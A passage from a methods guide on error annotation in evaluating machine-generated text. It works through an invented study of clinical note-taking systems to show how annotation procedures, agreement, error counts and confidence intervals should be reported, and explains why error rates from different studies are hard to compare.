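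| Annotators | Number, qualifications, training, pay and links to the developers | Six GPs, trained for a day, paid by the hour, with no links to either developer |
| Allocation | Who marked what, and what they could see | Each GP marked all three notes for 30 consultations, in random order and without system names |
| Time spent | Average and total | 24 minutes per consultation, including the recording; 86 hours in total |
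| Denominators | What each rate is a share of | Errors per note; share of all notes with a major or critical error |
| Agreement | Measure, number of texts, and result before discussion | A second GP marked the notes for 36 consultations. The two sets had 194 and 186 marks, with 110 in common (F1 0.58) |
| Adjudication | Who settled differences, and which marks count | A senior GP checked all six critical marks, kept three and changed three to major. Otherwise the first GP's marks count |
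| Uncertainty | Method and unit of resampling | 95% confidence intervals from resampling whole consultations |
| Raw annotations | Where to find them, or why they aren't public | All notes and marks online, including both GPs' original marks |

The total of 86 hours includes the second GP's work, so it covers 216 consultations at 24 minutes each. Without that detail, someone planning a similar study might divide the total by 180 and budget too much time per consultation.

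For the results, *Underreporting of errors in NLG output, and what to do about it* (2021) recommends a table with the number of errors of each type, along with agreement for each type and a discussion of what ended up under "other". The invented study's counts might look like this:

| | System A | System B | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect statements | 120 | 90 | 80 |
| Hallucinations | 60 | 40 | 45 |
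| Omissions | 180 | 140 | 165 |
| Other | 18 | 18 | 16 |
| **All errors** | **378** | **288** | **306** |
| Errors per note | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Notes with a major or critical error | 38 (21%) | 25 (14%) | 27 (15%) |
| Critical errors | 2 | 0 | 1 |

System A makes 0.5 more errors per note than System B, with a confidence interval of 0.15 to 0.85, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. System B averages 0.1 fewer errors per note than the doctors, but the interval runs from 0.4 fewer to 0.2 more, so the study can't support an advertisement claiming that System B is more accurate than a doctor. The study also doesn't show that System B is free of critical errors. It found none in 180 notes, but the true rate could still be as high as about 1.7%.

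The second set of marks can be used to estimate how many errors the GPs missed. The senior GP also reviewed the 36 consultations with two sets of marks and rejected 30 marks as mistaken, each made by only one GP. Of the remaining errors, the first GPs found 180 and the second GPs found 170, with 110 found by both. The proofreading formula from the section on agreement gives a total of about 278, so one GP finds at most about 65% of the errors. The true averages are probably well above 2.1, 1.6 and 1.7, though this doesn't affect the comparison unless GPs overlook one system's errors more often than another's.

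Evaluators can't always publish the marks. Patient records are confidential, and Reiter notes that researchers now sometimes keep test data private so that language models can't learn it in training. In such cases, evaluators can still publish the guidelines, the error counts for each text, and a few invented examples of marked text.

### Why error rates from different studies are hard to compare

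Comparing the hypothetical System B's 1.6 errors per note with the figure from another company's study is seldom meaningful, even when both studies are well done.

Annotators' thoroughness alone can make a large difference to error counts. Suppose a system makes four errors per note. Annotators who find half of them will report 2.0, and those who find three-quarters will report 3.0. That gap is twice as large as the one between Systems A and B, and it comes entirely from the annotators. Popović and Belz (2022) observe in *On reporting scores and agreement for error annotation tasks* that different people often see different numbers of errors in the same text. The count also depends on the procedure. A second pass like the one in *MQM Re-Annotation* adds more marks than it removes, so a company that pays for one will probably report more errors than a competitor that doesn't, although its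 product may be better.

Huidrom and Belz (2022) surveyed error annotation schemes for machine-written text and found little agreement about what the schemes should look like or how many types of error they should distinguish. Belz and Thomson warn that two studies may use the same name for different qualities, and the same is true of error categories. For example, "hallucination" may cover every unsupported statement in one study and only invented facts in another. Annotators in the same study can also count errors differently. Some of Thomson and Reiter's annotators marked a score with two wrong numbers as one error instead of two, and the researchers had to correct this.

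Error rates are also hard to compare when studies use different denominators. *Quantitative Fine-Grained Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems* (2018) divided the number of wrong words by the number of words in the translation, and counted each omission as one additional wrong word. A missing sentence therefore counted the same as a missing "not". Counting errors per segment would treat long mistranslations and omissions quite differently, and nobody can convert one rate into the other without the original marks.

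Even when the annotation rules are identical, the texts may not be equally difficult. Short mock consultations about common complaints offer fewer opportunities for error than a week in hospital.

Comparisons within a study are more trustworthy than comparisons across studies, because all the systems share the same texts, annotators and rules. When comparing systems from different studies, it is therefore somewhat safer to compare each system's errors relative to those of people in its own study. The LLM at UCSF made 1.6 times as many errors as the physicians in its study, while the invented System B made 0.94 times as many as those in its own. But the physicians in one study may have been more careful, or more rushed, than those in the other.

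A better solution is to re-annotate some of the other study's texts. If the other company has published its notes and recordings, the evaluator can mix 50 of its notes with the new ones and have the same annotators mark them all without knowing which is which. If the annotators find 3.0 errors per note where the earlier study reported 2.0, the two studies' rates aren't on the same scale. The new marks also allow a direct comparison of the systems, but only a rough one because the inputs differ. Where possible, it is better to run both systems on the same new inputs.
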